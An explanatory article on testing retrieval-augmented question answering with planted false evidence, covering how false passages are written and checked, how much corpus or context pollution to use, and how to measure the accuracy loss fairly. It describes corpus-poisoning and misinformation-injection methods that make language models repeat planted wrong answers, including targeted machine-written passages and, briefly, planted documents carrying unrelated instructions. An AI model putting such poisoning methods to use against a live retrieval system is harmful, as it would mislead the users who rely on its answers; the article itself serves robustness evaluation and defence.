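# Testing open-domain question answering on partly false evidence, and measuring the loss of accuracy fairly

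## What a test with false evidence measures

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering a question from passages that the system must first find in a large collection, such as an encyclopedia, a company's files or the web. Most systems today use a large language model to answer from the passages, an approach known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. RAG gives the model access to facts that were not in its training data. The answer also depends on what is in the collection, so a false document there can produce a false answer.

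A test with false evidence measures how often that happens. The tester asks the system a set of questions with known answers, adds passages that state wrong answers, asks the same questions again and compares the scores. The difference depends on much more than the model that writes the answers.

### One question and one false passage

One example question is which stadium hosted Super Bowl 50, the American football final of February 2016. The answer is Levi's Stadium in Santa Clara, California.

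The system searches a *corpus*, or collection of passages. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built theirs by cutting the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. That is too much text to read for every question, so a *retriever* first selects the k passages most relevant to the question, where k ranges from a handful to a hundred. Older retrievers such as BM25 score a passage by the words it shares with the question. Dense retrievers turn the question and every passage into vectors and pick the passages with vectors closest to the question's, which lets them match "bad guy" in a question with "villain" in a passage.

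A *reader* then produces the answer from the question and the k passages. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) introduced DrQA, which paired the two components by passing five Wikipedia articles to a neural network trained to mark the answer in the text. Current readers are mostly general language models that write the answer in their own words.

The last step is scoring, usually by *exact match*, the share of answers identical to a listed correct answer after minor normalisation. *SQuAD* (2016), a large set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, defines normalisation as ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". "The Levi's Stadium" therefore passes, while "Levi's Stadium in Santa Clara" fails unless the list includes it. Human answers reached only 77.0% on that dataset, mostly because people added or left out a non-essential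 phrase, so an exact match of 60% does not mean that 40% of the answers are wrong.

*Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (Pan, Kan and colleagues, 2021) adds false passages to the corpus. Crowd workers and a language model rewrote Wikipedia passages so that they contradicted the originals but still looked realistic. One false version moves the game to the Bank of America Stadium in Denver, Colorado.

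The retriever may not select a false passage, in which case the reader never receives it. Pan and colleagues added 2,023 human-written false passages to a million real ones, and BM25 ranked a passage with a fabricated answer in its top five for 44.58% of the questions. For the other questions, the reader received no such passage.

The reader may also receive the false passage and still answer correctly. In the same experiment, the exact match score of one reader, DeBERTa-V3, fell from 62.30% to 58.16%. This net loss of about four points is much smaller than the 44.58% of questions on which a false passage reached the reader.

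The false passage may instead change the reader's answer. The reader may name the Bank of America Stadium, give some other wrong answer, or decline to answer. Part of the damage can come from displacement, because a false passage in the top five takes the place of another passage, which may be the one with the right answer. When Pan and colleagues added about 40,000 false passages, BM25's top five contained the true evidence for 45.60% of the questions, down from 75.97%.

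According to *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023), both BM25 and the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues readily select false passages written by language models. This happens because they rank passages by how well the wording or meaning fits the question and cannot check whether the content is true.

### What the reader already knows

Many readers could name the stadium without any passages. They would be using *parametric knowledge*, which is information from training stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When a passage contradicts this knowledge, the output has to favour one or the other.

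Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, swapped names inside a passage, a technique called entity substitution. In their example, the model is asked whom the United States fought in the First World War. The altered passage says the country declared war on Taiwan, but the model still answers Germany. How often a model keeps the original answer depends a good deal on the set-up. Longpre and colleagues gave the reader one passage. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the test with up to a hundred passages and altered every mention of the answer. They computed a memorisation ratio, which is the share of original answers among all answers that were either the original or the substitute. It was 27% in the one-passage study and 3.6% for a reader trained and run with a hundred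 passages. Their explanation is that a reader learns to copy from the passages if its retriever nearly always found the answer during training. When only some of the passages were altered, so that they disagreed, the models tended to prefer the answer that matched their parametric knowledge.

Whether the model learned the answer in training matters even more. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, wrote false passages for 3,629 questions about dated news events and allowed the models to use both the passage and their parametric knowledge. GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer on 42.7% of the questions about events before its training cutoff and on 92.0% of those about later events. The two sets contain different questions, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but the gap is hard to explain without a difference in parametric knowledge.

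Researchers also disagree about which behaviour is correct. Longpre and colleagues want the reader to answer "Taiwan", because they were worried about models that recite memorised answers and disregard the text. Lai and Huang still treat the true answer as correct and count it as a failure when the reader adopts the planted one. A reader that always follows its passages would do very well on the 2021 test and very badly on the 2026 one.

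### False, irrelevant and outdated passages

A *false passage* states or implies a wrong answer to the question, while an irrelevant passage just doesn't help. Both can lower accuracy. To separate their effects, Pan and colleagues gave readers the true passage together with either three false versions of it or three random Wikipedia passages. DeBERTa-V3 scored 87.25% with the random passages and 75.00% with the false ones. Human crowd workers scored 86.57% and 69.13%. The amount of extra text was comparable, so length alone does not explain the loss. But random passages are easy to dismiss, so a stricter control would use passages on the right topic that don't contain the answer.

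Some evidence misleads without stating anything false. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, collected Reddit posts about claims by US presidential candidates and labelled a post "misleading" if GPT-4, given only that post, reached the wrong verdict on the claim. Such posts often mislead through framing or omission. The label describes only the effect on GPT-4, and people were usually not misled by the posts.

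Outdated evidence differs from plain falsehood because it was once correct. A passage crediting Germany with a record 36 medals at one Winter Olympics and a passage crediting Norway with a record 39 can both have been true when they were written. Outdated evidence seems to be far more common than plain falsehood in real search results. Of the 458 queries in the dataset used by *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026), 62 involved outdated information and five involved misinformation. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), which introduced those categories, scores the two together because in both cases the system has to pick the correct answer from conflicting sources. A tester still has reason to separate them, because outdated evidence requires an answer key with a date, and a reader model's old training data may support the outdated passage.

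"Contamination" here refers only to false evidence in the corpus or in the retrieved passages. In machine learning, the word can also mean the leaking of test questions into a model's training data. Longpre and colleagues found that readers relied on memorised answers more often for questions they had seen in training, so leaked questions can make a reader seem more resistant to false passages than it would be on new questions.

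### How the practice arose

Researchers working on question answering long assumed that the corpus was accurate, since it was usually Wikipedia. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues altered the passage given to the reader model, and Pan and colleagues added false text to the corpus that the retriever searches, in a paper they later revised with newer models. In 2022 Chen, Zhang and Choi tested models on many passages that disagree, and by 2023 researchers were using large language models to write the false text. Security researchers adopted much the same set-up to study deliberate attacks. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of that work by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), lists two common measures, accuracy and the attack success rate, which is the share of answers that give the planted wrong answer. Newer benchmarks are closer to actual use. Zeng and colleagues took their misleading evidence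 from real discussions, *DRNOISE* (2026) adds a single false document to a corpus that an AI agent searches on its own, and Lai and Huang designed their question set so that testers can add new events as models learn about the old ones.

### Why the drop does not belong to the reader alone

Tran and colleagues write the whole pipeline as one expression:

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the question, D the corpus, R the retriever, F the reader, P the instruction prompt and y the answer. A test with false evidence changes D and observes y, so everything between the two affects the result. The table illustrates this with figures from Pan and colleagues. It gives the exact match of a single reader, DeBERTa-V3, and the change from the clean corpus in percentage points.

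| False passages added to a million real ones | With BM25 | With ColBERT-V2, a dense retriever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.30 | 67.54 |
| 2,023 written by people | 58.16 (−4.14) | 59.02 (−8.52) |
| About 40,000 by people and a model, without knowing the questions | 48.14 (−14.16) | 45.46 (−22.08) |
| 10,101 by a model, aimed at the test questions | 29.52 (−32.78) | 28.93 (−38.61) |

A report could accurately give this reader's loss as 4 points or as 39. The amount of false text does not determine the loss either, since under BM25 the 10,101 targeted passages reduced accuracy more than twice as much as the 40,000 general ones. The reader scored higher with ColBERT-V2 than with BM25 on the clean corpus, but its score fell further on every polluted one. Pan and colleagues suggest that a more accurate retriever is also better at finding false passages that look relevant.

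Changing the reader mattered less in this experiment. With BM25 and the human-written passages, the five readers that Pan and colleagues tested lost between 3.98 and 5.25 points. All five were similar types of model fine-tuned on the same questions, so the narrow range is weak evidence about readers in general. Lai and Huang, by contrast, found that o4-mini adopted 33.9% of the planted answers and GPT-4.1-mini adopted 82.1%, under the same prompt and on the same older events.

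Changing the prompt can affect the result as much as changing the model. When Lai and Huang told GPT-5.1 to check the passage's reliability but answer from it, adoption on the older events rose from 42.7% to 74.8%.

"Accuracy fell by X%" could refer to several different figures for the same drop. The smallest drop in the table is 4.14 percentage points, or 6.6% of the clean score. Measured by F1, which gives partial credit to answers that share some words with the correct one, it is 3.03 points.

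### The clean and closed-book conditions

The *clean condition* uses the same questions, corpus, retriever, reader, prompt and scoring as the test, but adds no false passages. Its accuracy is the baseline for measuring the loss, and it also limits how large that loss can be. In *DRNOISE*, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B dropped by only 7.3 points, but the model had answered just 13.0% of the tasks correctly in the clean condition. On the tasks it had solved, it gave the planted answer 61.3% of the time once the false document was present.

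A test's clean condition can easily include false evidence by mistake. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the same study chose how many passages to corrupt using a formula that never returned zero, so its supposed baseline contained a corrupted passage. With that passage, the system answered 102 of 147 questions correctly, compared with 115 without corruption. After the correction, two runs on identical clean prompts gave 115 and 114 correct answers.

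In the *closed-book condition* the reader answers the same questions with no retrieved passages. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which used closed-book questions to measure how much a model had stored in training. In a test with false evidence, the condition shows how much the passages helped before any false evidence was introduced, and sometimes they lowered accuracy. Fasolino's system, a small Llama model told to answer only from the context, scored 83.7% closed-book and 77.6% with clean passages. Given true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer every time, so it was following the instruction even where it knew the answer. The test had only 37 distinct questions, most of them about famous subjects, and the closed-book run necessarily used a different prompt. Zeng and colleagues found a similar effect on a larger scale, with every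 system they tested doing worse with potentially misleading retrieval than with none. However, their task was to judge claims true or false, where guessing gets about half right.

A tester can also use the closed-book answers to separate the questions a model can answer alone from those it can't. An error on a question the model could answer alone suggests that the false passage overrode its knowledge, while on the others the passage may only have supplied an answer the model lacked. GPT-5.1 answered 1,422 of 1,825 older questions correctly without a passage. On those, Lai and Huang's instruction to check but prefer the passage raised adoption of the planted answer by 37.3 points, compared with 13.9 points on the questions the model had missed.

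### The steps of an evaluation

A complete evaluation runs roughly in this order:

1. Choose the questions, list the acceptable answers and record the date on which those answers hold.
2. Fix the corpus, the retriever, k, the reader and its settings, the prompt and the scoring rule.
3. Run the closed-book condition and note which questions the reader can answer alone.
4. Run the clean condition, and confirm that no planted passage is present.
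5. Write the false passages. Check that each one supports its planted answer and does not also give the correct one.
6. Add them in increasing amounts and leave everything else unchanged. Such a series is a *contamination sweep*. For every question, log how many false passages reached the reader, which gives their share of the context.
7. Score all conditions by the same rule, and keep planted answers, other errors and refusals apart.
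8. Compute the loss against the clean condition, as a relative drop or a loss rate for example, and estimate how much of it could be chance.
9. Report the result together with the choices made in steps 1 and 2.

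## Writing the false passages and checking them

Some false passages mislead question-answering models much more often than others, so the loss of accuracy in a test depends partly on how the tester made the false text. The five common methods are to swap the answer for another name, blank out parts of a real passage and have a model refill them, pay people to rewrite passages, have a language model write new ones, or collect misleading text from the web. Each method can produce passages that don't support the intended wrong answer, so testers need to check them before use.

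### Swapping the answer for another name

Entity substitution is the most popular way to test systems on conflicting evidence, according to *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024). In the version by Longpre and colleagues, software that recognises names first checks whether the correct answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location, and drops the question if not. It then picks another answer of the same type from the dataset and replaces every occurrence of the correct one with it. For example, one question asks whom you meet at the gates of heaven. Saint Peter guards them in the original passage, but the altered one describes "gates in the clouds, guarded by Mary Quant", a British fashion designer.

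The method takes little effort and changes only a name, so the two versions of the passage have nearly the same length, wording and style. Any change in the answer is therefore most likely due to the swapped name. The tester also knows exactly which wrong answer to look for. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) applies the method at scale, with a bank of 76,953 replacement names from 19,035 SQuAD passages. Its matching rule accepts an exact match between the answer and a recognised name, or a partial match if the two share enough characters. Partial matches keep more questions in the test, but the recognised name may be shorter than the answer, so that replacing it leaves part of the answer in the passage.

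Some swaps produce nonsense because the types are coarse. In Longpre and colleagues' data, one altered passage has New Amsterdam defeating the Bay of Pigs invasion, and another has "1000 sq metres farmers" in the United States. Human graders judged 84% of same-type swaps grammatical, compared with 98% of the original passages. When asked to mark the answer in the text, they marked the planted answer in 82% of the altered passages and the correct answer in 91% of the originals. So even a reader that followed every passage literally would not always give the planted answer.

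Editing a passage can also lower measured accuracy without making the passage false. Longpre and colleagues tested this by replacing answers with other names for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". On questions that the reader had answered correctly before the edit, it now gave neither name at least 15% of the time. Part of this comes from scoring, since in a sample of 40 such answers, 40% were variants of the original answer that exact match had rejected. A tester who uses entity substitution can run the same control to see how much of the loss would occur without any false information.

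A larger problem is that the rest of the passage still describes the right answer. In one example from *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a sentence calls London the capital of the USA and places the Washington Monument there, but ChatGPT still answers Washington D.C. The eight models in the study often kept their original answers when the evidence was made by this kind of substitution, even when instructed to answer from the passage. If models rarely give the planted answer in a substitution test, the reason may only be that the passages were easy to recognize as false.

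### Refilling and rewriting real passages

Changing several details together makes a passage more consistent. Pan and colleagues automated this with a program called BART-FG. In each sentence, the program blanks out a span of text, and a language model called BART fills the gap with a different phrase. They had trained BART on Wikipedia to fill such gaps using the article's opening sentence and the sentences on either side. The program makes its edits one after another, so later ones can fit earlier ones. For example, if it has changed the location of the Super Bowl from "Santa Clara" to "Atlanta", it can then change "California" to "Georgia".

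BART-FG can blank out either names or whole grammatical phrases and produce ten versions of a passage with almost no effort. However, unless the tester marks the span that holds the answer, the model may leave the answer unchanged and alter everything else.

People can make changes that are harder to automate. Pan and colleagues paid 104 crowd workers to turn real Wikipedia passages into false ones, at one dollar per passage for about five minutes' work. Each worker had to make at least one more edit than the passage had sentences, and one edit had to rewrite at least half a sentence. The edits had to contradict the original on a point that someone might ask about, without obvious errors such as placing New York City in California. One worker changed a sentence about Nikola Tesla's working hours to "Tesla worked every day but Sunday". Another swapped "former" and "latter" in a comparison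 of two fields of computer science, which reversed the meaning without changing any names.

The workers did not see the test questions either, so the false information in each passage was not necessarily on the point a given question was about.

### Passages written by a language model

A language model can write a new passage that supports a chosen wrong answer. Xie and colleagues first asked each model a question without evidence and recorded its answer, then chose a different answer of the same type and had ChatGPT make up evidence for it. One passage begins "Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France", then mentions the royal palace and the seat of government there, and contains nothing that suggests Paris.

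With a passage like this as the only evidence, the models readily gave the new answer. The same models had resisted swapped names, so the difference comes from the passages. Coherence is only part of the reason, because a passage written to order also addresses the question more directly and repeats the answer in more than one way.

Most recent tests use some form of this method, including the GPT-3.5 study of misinformation pollution and Lai and Huang's work on news events. It is inexpensive, works for answers that aren't names, and lets the tester choose the wrong answer in advance.

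Xie and colleagues' passages can be true, which is a problem for a tester who borrows them as false evidence. They were written to contradict the model's answer, which may itself be wrong. GPT-4 answered 48.7% of the questions in one of their datasets incorrectly. In one example, a model answered that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage written to contradict it correctly named Otto Preminger. A tester has to compare the planted answer with the answer key as well as with the model's answer.

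### Misleading text from the web

Text that people wrote for their own purposes avoids the artificiality of the other methods. For example, Zeng and colleagues built RAGuard by collecting Reddit posts for 2,648 political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. They used GPT-4 to turn each claim into search keywords, then retrieved up to ten posts per claim through a Google search limited to Reddit. Of the dataset's 16,331 posts, 1,812 are labeled "misleading" because they misled GPT-4.

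In one misleading post, a user asks "Is it normal to be taxed this much?", and models treated the complaint as support for a claim about a tax rise. In another case, the claim concerned job growth in the 2000s, but the post gave accurate figures for 2024. A generator that only replaces facts would not produce either kind of evidence.

Reddit posts give the tester less control, because they have no matching true versions and the tester can't vary one feature at a time. The selection procedure also affects the scores, since the misleading posts were chosen because they had already misled a language model. All eight models that Zeng and colleagues tested scored below 50% when they saw only these posts, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fell from 74.51% without evidence to 35.98%. These scores describe a worst case, not the effect of an average Reddit post. The misleading posts also cover only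 788 of the claims, so a fair baseline needs the models' accuracy without evidence on those same claims.

Constructed passages can inflate results in another way. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) compares real evidence for fact-checking with two synthetic datasets. The synthetic passages exaggerated features that are rare in real retrieved text, which made models appear to use the context more than they did with real evidence. A test with constructed passages helps identify what causes an error, but its error rate may not carry over to a live system.

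### Five polluted corpora

Pan and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same SQuAD questions in their experiment with a million Wikipedia passages. The table gives the exact match scores, in per cent, for all five readers when BM25 retrieved five passages per question. These readers mark an answer in the text and are much smaller than current language models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

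| False passages | Number added | RoBERTa | SpanBERT | Longformer | ELECTRA | DeBERTa-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.72 | 55.58 | 56.40 | 55.41 | 62.30 |
| Rewritten by people | 2,023 | 48.47 | 51.20 | 52.39 | 51.43 | 58.16 |
| Regenerated phrases | 19,796 | 46.07 | 46.47 | 47.69 | 45.84 | 50.88 |
| Regenerated names | 18,233 | 42.23 | 44.01 | 45.25 | 43.40 | 48.74 |
| All of the above | about 40,000 | 41.96 | 44.18 | 44.93 | 42.69 | 48.14 |
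| Regenerated answers to the test questions | 10,101 | 25.29 | 25.55 | 26.92 | 25.42 | 29.52 |

Every reader lost the least accuracy with the human-written passages, but this does not show that people write the least harmful passages, because there were also far fewer of them. People wrote 2,023, one for each original, while the program supplied 18,233 with regenerated names, about nine per original, and more versions have more chances to reach the reader. BM25 ranked a passage with a fabricated answer first for 7.11% of the questions with the human-written passages, 21.33% with the regenerated names and 46.60% with the targeted ones.

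Dividing the loss by the number of passages would not make the comparison fair, because the effect levels off as passages are added. The corpus that combined all the untargeted passages had more than twice as many as the corpus with regenerated names alone, but no reader's score differed by more than 0.71 points between the two. Once several versions of a passage are candidates for five places, further versions mostly displace one another.

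Two of the methods can be compared at equal numbers of passages. Pan and colleagues added increasing numbers of passages, either with regenerated names or targeted at the questions, and DeBERTa-V3's score fell much faster with the targeted ones. This is what one would expect if every targeted passage changes the answer to a test question.

They also compared human-written and machine-made false passages without a retriever. Each reader received the true passage and three false versions of it: one written by a person, one with machine-regenerated names and one with machine-regenerated phrases. Most of the wrong answers that readers took from false passages came from the machine-made versions, even though the human edits were subtler.

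This result supports machine writing less than it seems to. Two of the three false versions were machine-made, so they would account for two thirds of the errors even if all three were equally deceptive. The program that regenerated names replaced every name it recognised, while a human editor may have left the relevant one alone. Pan and colleagues point out that SQuAD questions need little reasoning and that most answers are names, which favours a program that replaces names. Human edits might well be more deceptive on questions about causes or comparisons.

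### How far the false answer is from the truth

A false passage can be slightly wrong or absurd, and this affects how often a model repeats its answer. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured the effect in *ClashEval*, using 1,294 questions in six domains, including drug doses, news and place names. They gave the model one document per question and altered the answer in it by set amounts. They wrote ten false versions of most numerical answers, from a tenth to ten times the true value, and shifted years by up to a century in either direction. They altered names to three degrees, so "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", the invented "Bilgorn Grevalle" or the comical "Blob Lawnface".

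The models adopted the altered answer less often the further it was from the truth. One question asks for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which the source document gives as 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It changed its answer to 45 mg when the document was altered to give that figure, but kept 20 mg when the altered figure was 3, 12 or 300 mg. Since 20 mg was also wrong, a model can reject a false value and still answer incorrectly.

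Across all the alterations, GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer in 60.8% of the cases it had answered correctly on its own, and Claude Opus did so in 31.3% of its own such cases. Both figures are averages over small and large errors. The models would look more robust in a test that used only tenfold errors and more fragile in a test of near misses. Two studies may therefore report different rates of "adoption of false answers" only because they used errors of different sizes.

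Adoption also depends on the model's confidence in its own answer. Wu and colleagues found that when the probability a model had given its own answer was ten percentage points higher, adoption was 1 to 4.5 points lower, depending on the domain. The same false passage can be more plausible to a model with less firm knowledge of the subject.

Longpre and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with crude errors. When they replaced a date or number with a name, such as a person's, their reader kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. On such questions, it was also more likely to adopt a substitute answer that named a famous person than one that named an obscure person. It is therefore worth recording the type and popularity of each substitute and the size of any numerical change, and reporting results separately for small and large errors. Very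 small errors need careful scoring, because a lenient scorer may accept "Rob Greene" as a misspelling of "Bob Green".

### Checking the passages

A false passage has to support the wrong answer clearly enough that a reader relying on it would give that answer. Xie and colleagues checked this with a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another. They kept a question only if the passage for the tested model's own answer and the opposing passage each supported its answer. The inference model was right on 99% of the 200 examples they checked by hand. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, which would matter in a test that looks for differences of a few points.

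Filtering questions separately for each model can make a comparison unfair. Xie and colleagues also removed questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own supporting passage, a sign that its first answer wasn't stable. This happened on 2.3% of the questions for Llama2-70B and 16.6% for Vicuna-33B. After all the checks, 9,544 questions from the same dataset remained for GPT-4 and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B. Scores on such different sets don't show which model is more robust, so testers who filter this way should compare readers on the questions that remain for all of them.

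The planted answer must also be wrong, which is hard to guarantee because many questions have several correct answers, depending on how one reads them or on the date. If random substitution picks one of these, the test counts a correct answer as a failure. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues deliberately used valid alternative answers as substitutes. On questions whose answers depend on time or place, the model seemed to adopt the valid alternatives more often than random names, though the sample was very small.

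The answer key can also be wrong. One example in *ClashEval* gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for the men's 10,000 metres in speed skating, which would mean a speed of about 200 metres per second. GPT-4o had written the question and extracted the answer from a Wikipedia page. Multiplying that answer by ten to make a false one gives about eight minutes, which is closer to the truth than the reference answer. Checking a sample of questions against the original sources would catch many such mistakes.

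Next, the passage must not contain the right answer under another name. Software that replaces "Saint Peter" can miss "Simon Peter" or "Petrus". Longpre and colleagues took their alternative names from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and a tester can search each false passage for every name on such a list. But a search will not find descriptions. The passage about Mary Quant still refers to "the keeper of the 'keys to the kingdom'", which identifies Saint Peter without naming him. To catch these descriptions, a person has to read the passage or a strong model has to list every answer it supports.

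Plausibility needs a judgment as well. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a written rubric for this. Their dataset, DRQA, contains 568 invented facts about fictional organisations, such as a supermarket chain cutting its food waste by 8%. They instructed a language model to write wrong answers in the same format, for example by changing 8% to 15% or by moving a date 6 to 18 months. The model then built an email, a chat or a report around each one. A model acting as judge passed a document only if it met two conditions:

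- The claimed answer is factually and specifically different from the correct one.
- The claimed answer would sound credible to a naive reader and is not obviously absurd.

Li and colleagues had failed documents rewritten and rechecked, then inspected the remaining failures by hand. Inventing the facts also solved some of the earlier problems, because no planted answer can turn out to be true according to an outside source. None of the three readers answered a single question correctly without documents. But such a dataset can't show whether false evidence overrides answers a reader could otherwise give from memory.

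The rubric takes the claimed answer from the generator's record and includes no check that the document states it or that the correct answer is absent. The judge was also given only the first 2,000 characters of each document. Other testers should give the judge the whole text, ask which answer it supports, and accept the document only if it supports the planted answer and no other.

False documents can be recognizable by their style even when their content is plausible. Li and colleagues added phrases such as "pretty sure" and "last I heard" to the false documents to imitate informal messages. In the larger version of the dataset, at least 441 of the 1,136 false documents state their own date, while none of the 568 correct ones do. A reader could learn to avoid hedged or dated documents without judging any facts. A simple safeguard is to remove the answers from the passages and test whether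 a classifier can still tell true passages from false ones. If it can, the two groups differ in style, and the tester should rewrite the passages.

### Keeping the generator apart from the reader

When a language model writes the false passages and people wrote the true ones, a preference for machine-written text can be mistaken for a tendency to believe false evidence. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) reports such a preference in four models. When a retrieved passage and a generated passage supported different answers, the models tended to follow the generated one. Three of the models most strongly preferred passages they had generated themselves, while Llama 2 7B most strongly preferred those generated by Llama 2 13B.

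This suggests that a GPT model would look unfairly fragile in a test with GPT-written passages. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, examined the same results and found the evidence that models favour their own text in particular weaker than it looked. The average bias towards the generated passage was 0.595 when a model read its own text, nearly as high (0.555) when it read text by another model of the same family, and 0.393 across families. A model could also favour a passage it wrote from memory because the passage repeats the answer it would give anyway. A tester can remove most of this second effect by specifying the wrong answer that the passage must support.

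Żatuchin also re-analysed a larger experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between human and machine descriptions of the same products, papers and films. The models shared a preference for machine-written text. On products, each picked GPT-4's description 77% to 95% of the time. Any extra preference for a model's own text averaged 1.9 percentage points, which was within the range of chance, but the experiment could reliably detect only a preference of about 3.4 points or more. The result suggests that using an unrelated generator is not enough to remove the bias, although choosing between product descriptions differs from answering from evidence.

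The evidence on whether models prefer their own text in question answering is mixed. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) found little such preference when the generated passages were paraphrases of human ones. On one dataset, a GPT model favoured truthful human passages over its own false ones 70.3% of the time, and a LLaMA model did so 81.4% of the time. But the GPT model strongly preferred its own passages when they had been written directly from a question and an answer, which is how most testers now produce false passages.

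If a model writes the false passages from the question and the planted answer, the best remedy is to have the same model write matching true passages from the question and the correct answer. Any preference for machine-written or tailored text then applies equally to both. The generator should come from a different model family than the readers under test. If the readers cover every major family, the tester can use two or more generators and check whether the readers' ranking depends on which one wrote the passages. In a small check of this kind on 1,000 examples, Xie and colleagues found models equally receptive to passages by ChatGPT and GPT-4, though the comparison is limited because both generators come from one company.

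The same concern applies when a model selects the passages. Zeng and colleagues had two other models repeat part of GPT-4's labelling. Their agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa to correct for chance, was 0.79 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.65 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, so some posts counted as misleading only because GPT-4 had misread them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 31.7% of its starting value, a smaller drop than any other model's except the small OLMo-1B's, even though the posts were chosen for misleading its close relative GPT-4.

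## Setting the share of false evidence

Once the false passages pass these checks, the tester must decide how many to use and where in the system to put them. "40% false" might describe the whole corpus or only the few passages that reach the reader model, and the same system can score very differently in the two cases.

### Four places to set the amount

A tester can set the amount of false evidence at four levels:

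- **Corpus.** The tester adds false passages until they make up a chosen fraction of everything the system can search. In the polluted corpora of Pan and colleagues, this fraction ran from 0.2% to 4.0%.
- **Article.** The tester falsifies a whole article, so that all the passages cut from it agree. Researchers have run sweeps of this kind on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two widely used question sets.
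- **Question.** The tester adds a fixed number of false passages about each test question, often between one and five.
- **Context.** The tester bypasses the retriever and decides which of the k passages shown to the reader are false.

At the first three levels, the test covers the whole system, because the retriever still has to find the false passages. The results are closer to actual use, but a small loss of accuracy doesn't show whether the reader answered correctly despite the false passages or never received them. Setting the context directly isolates the reader, though it may give the reader combinations of passages that no retriever would select. If there is time for both kinds of test, using the same false passages in each helps.

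### Why corpus share and context share differ

A retriever picks passages that fit the question, so the share of false passages in the context can differ greatly from their share in the corpus. If five passages were drawn at random from the corpus containing Pan and colleagues' human-written false passages, about 1% of the questions would get one of those false passages, compared with 44.58% when BM25 retrieved the passages.

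In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted documents in SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific documents with 300 test queries. They first planted five documents for one query at a time, just under 0.1% of the corpus. BM25 ranked all five in its top ten for every query, so they filled half of the retrieved set. They then planted five documents for each of the 300 queries at once. The corpus share rose to 22.45%, more than 200 times as high, but the average number of planted documents in the top ten rose only from 5.00 to 6.22.

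The additional 1.22 documents were aimed at other queries. This matters when a tester puts the false passages for all questions into one index, which is convenient. In the shared index, BM25's top ten contained a relevant document for 55% of the queries, compared with 74% when each query had its own contaminated index and 80% in the clean condition. These figures measure only retrieval, because Sung and colleagues did not test a reader. Their planted documents also repeated the query and carried unrelated instructions instead of wrong answers.

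A high corpus share can also produce a low context share. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 queries and added up to twenty machine-written articles per query. Some articles combined material from the search results. Others were written without it, and a model then replaced facts in them with plausible errors. In both cases the machine-written articles made up 67% of the final pool, but the rankers selected very different numbers of them.

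*RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) built a collection with twelve altered versions of every clean document. Altered documents made up 92% of the collection and about 79% of what the retriever returned.

| Planted documents | Share of the collection | Share of the retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| Sung and colleagues, one query at a time, BM25 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Sung and colleagues, all queries at once, BM25 | 22% | 62% |
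| Yu and colleagues, articles built from search results, BM25 | 67% | 81% |
| Yu and colleagues, articles with planted errors, BM25 | 67% | 19% |
| Yu and colleagues, articles with planted errors, language-model ranker | 67% | 0.1% |
| Yang and colleagues, altered documents, dense retriever | 92% | 79% |

None of these percentages is strictly a share of false passages. Yu and colleagues planted errors in articles, but a model acting as judge still rated 38% of those articles as correct. Half of Yang and colleagues' altered versions contain typos or filler instead of a wrong answer. A tester should count a passage as false only if it supports a wrong answer to the question being asked, and should report the share of false passages in the corpus separately from the share in the context.

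### One average share, two different tests

Even the context share can be ambiguous if a report gives only its average. Suppose that a reader receives five passages and that 40% of them should be false. The tester could make each passage false with probability 0.4, independently of the others, or make exactly two of the five false for every question. With independent draws, the probability of getting m false passages is

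P(m) = C(5, m) × 0.4^m × 0.6^(5−m)

where C(5, m) is the number of ways to choose m passages out of five.

| False passages among the five | Questions, with independent draws | Questions, with two fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 25.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 34.6% | 100% |
| 3 | 23.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 0% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0% |

If each of five passages is independently made false with probability 0.4, 7.8% of questions get no false passages and 31.7% get three or more. Making exactly two of the five false gives every question some false evidence, but never a majority.

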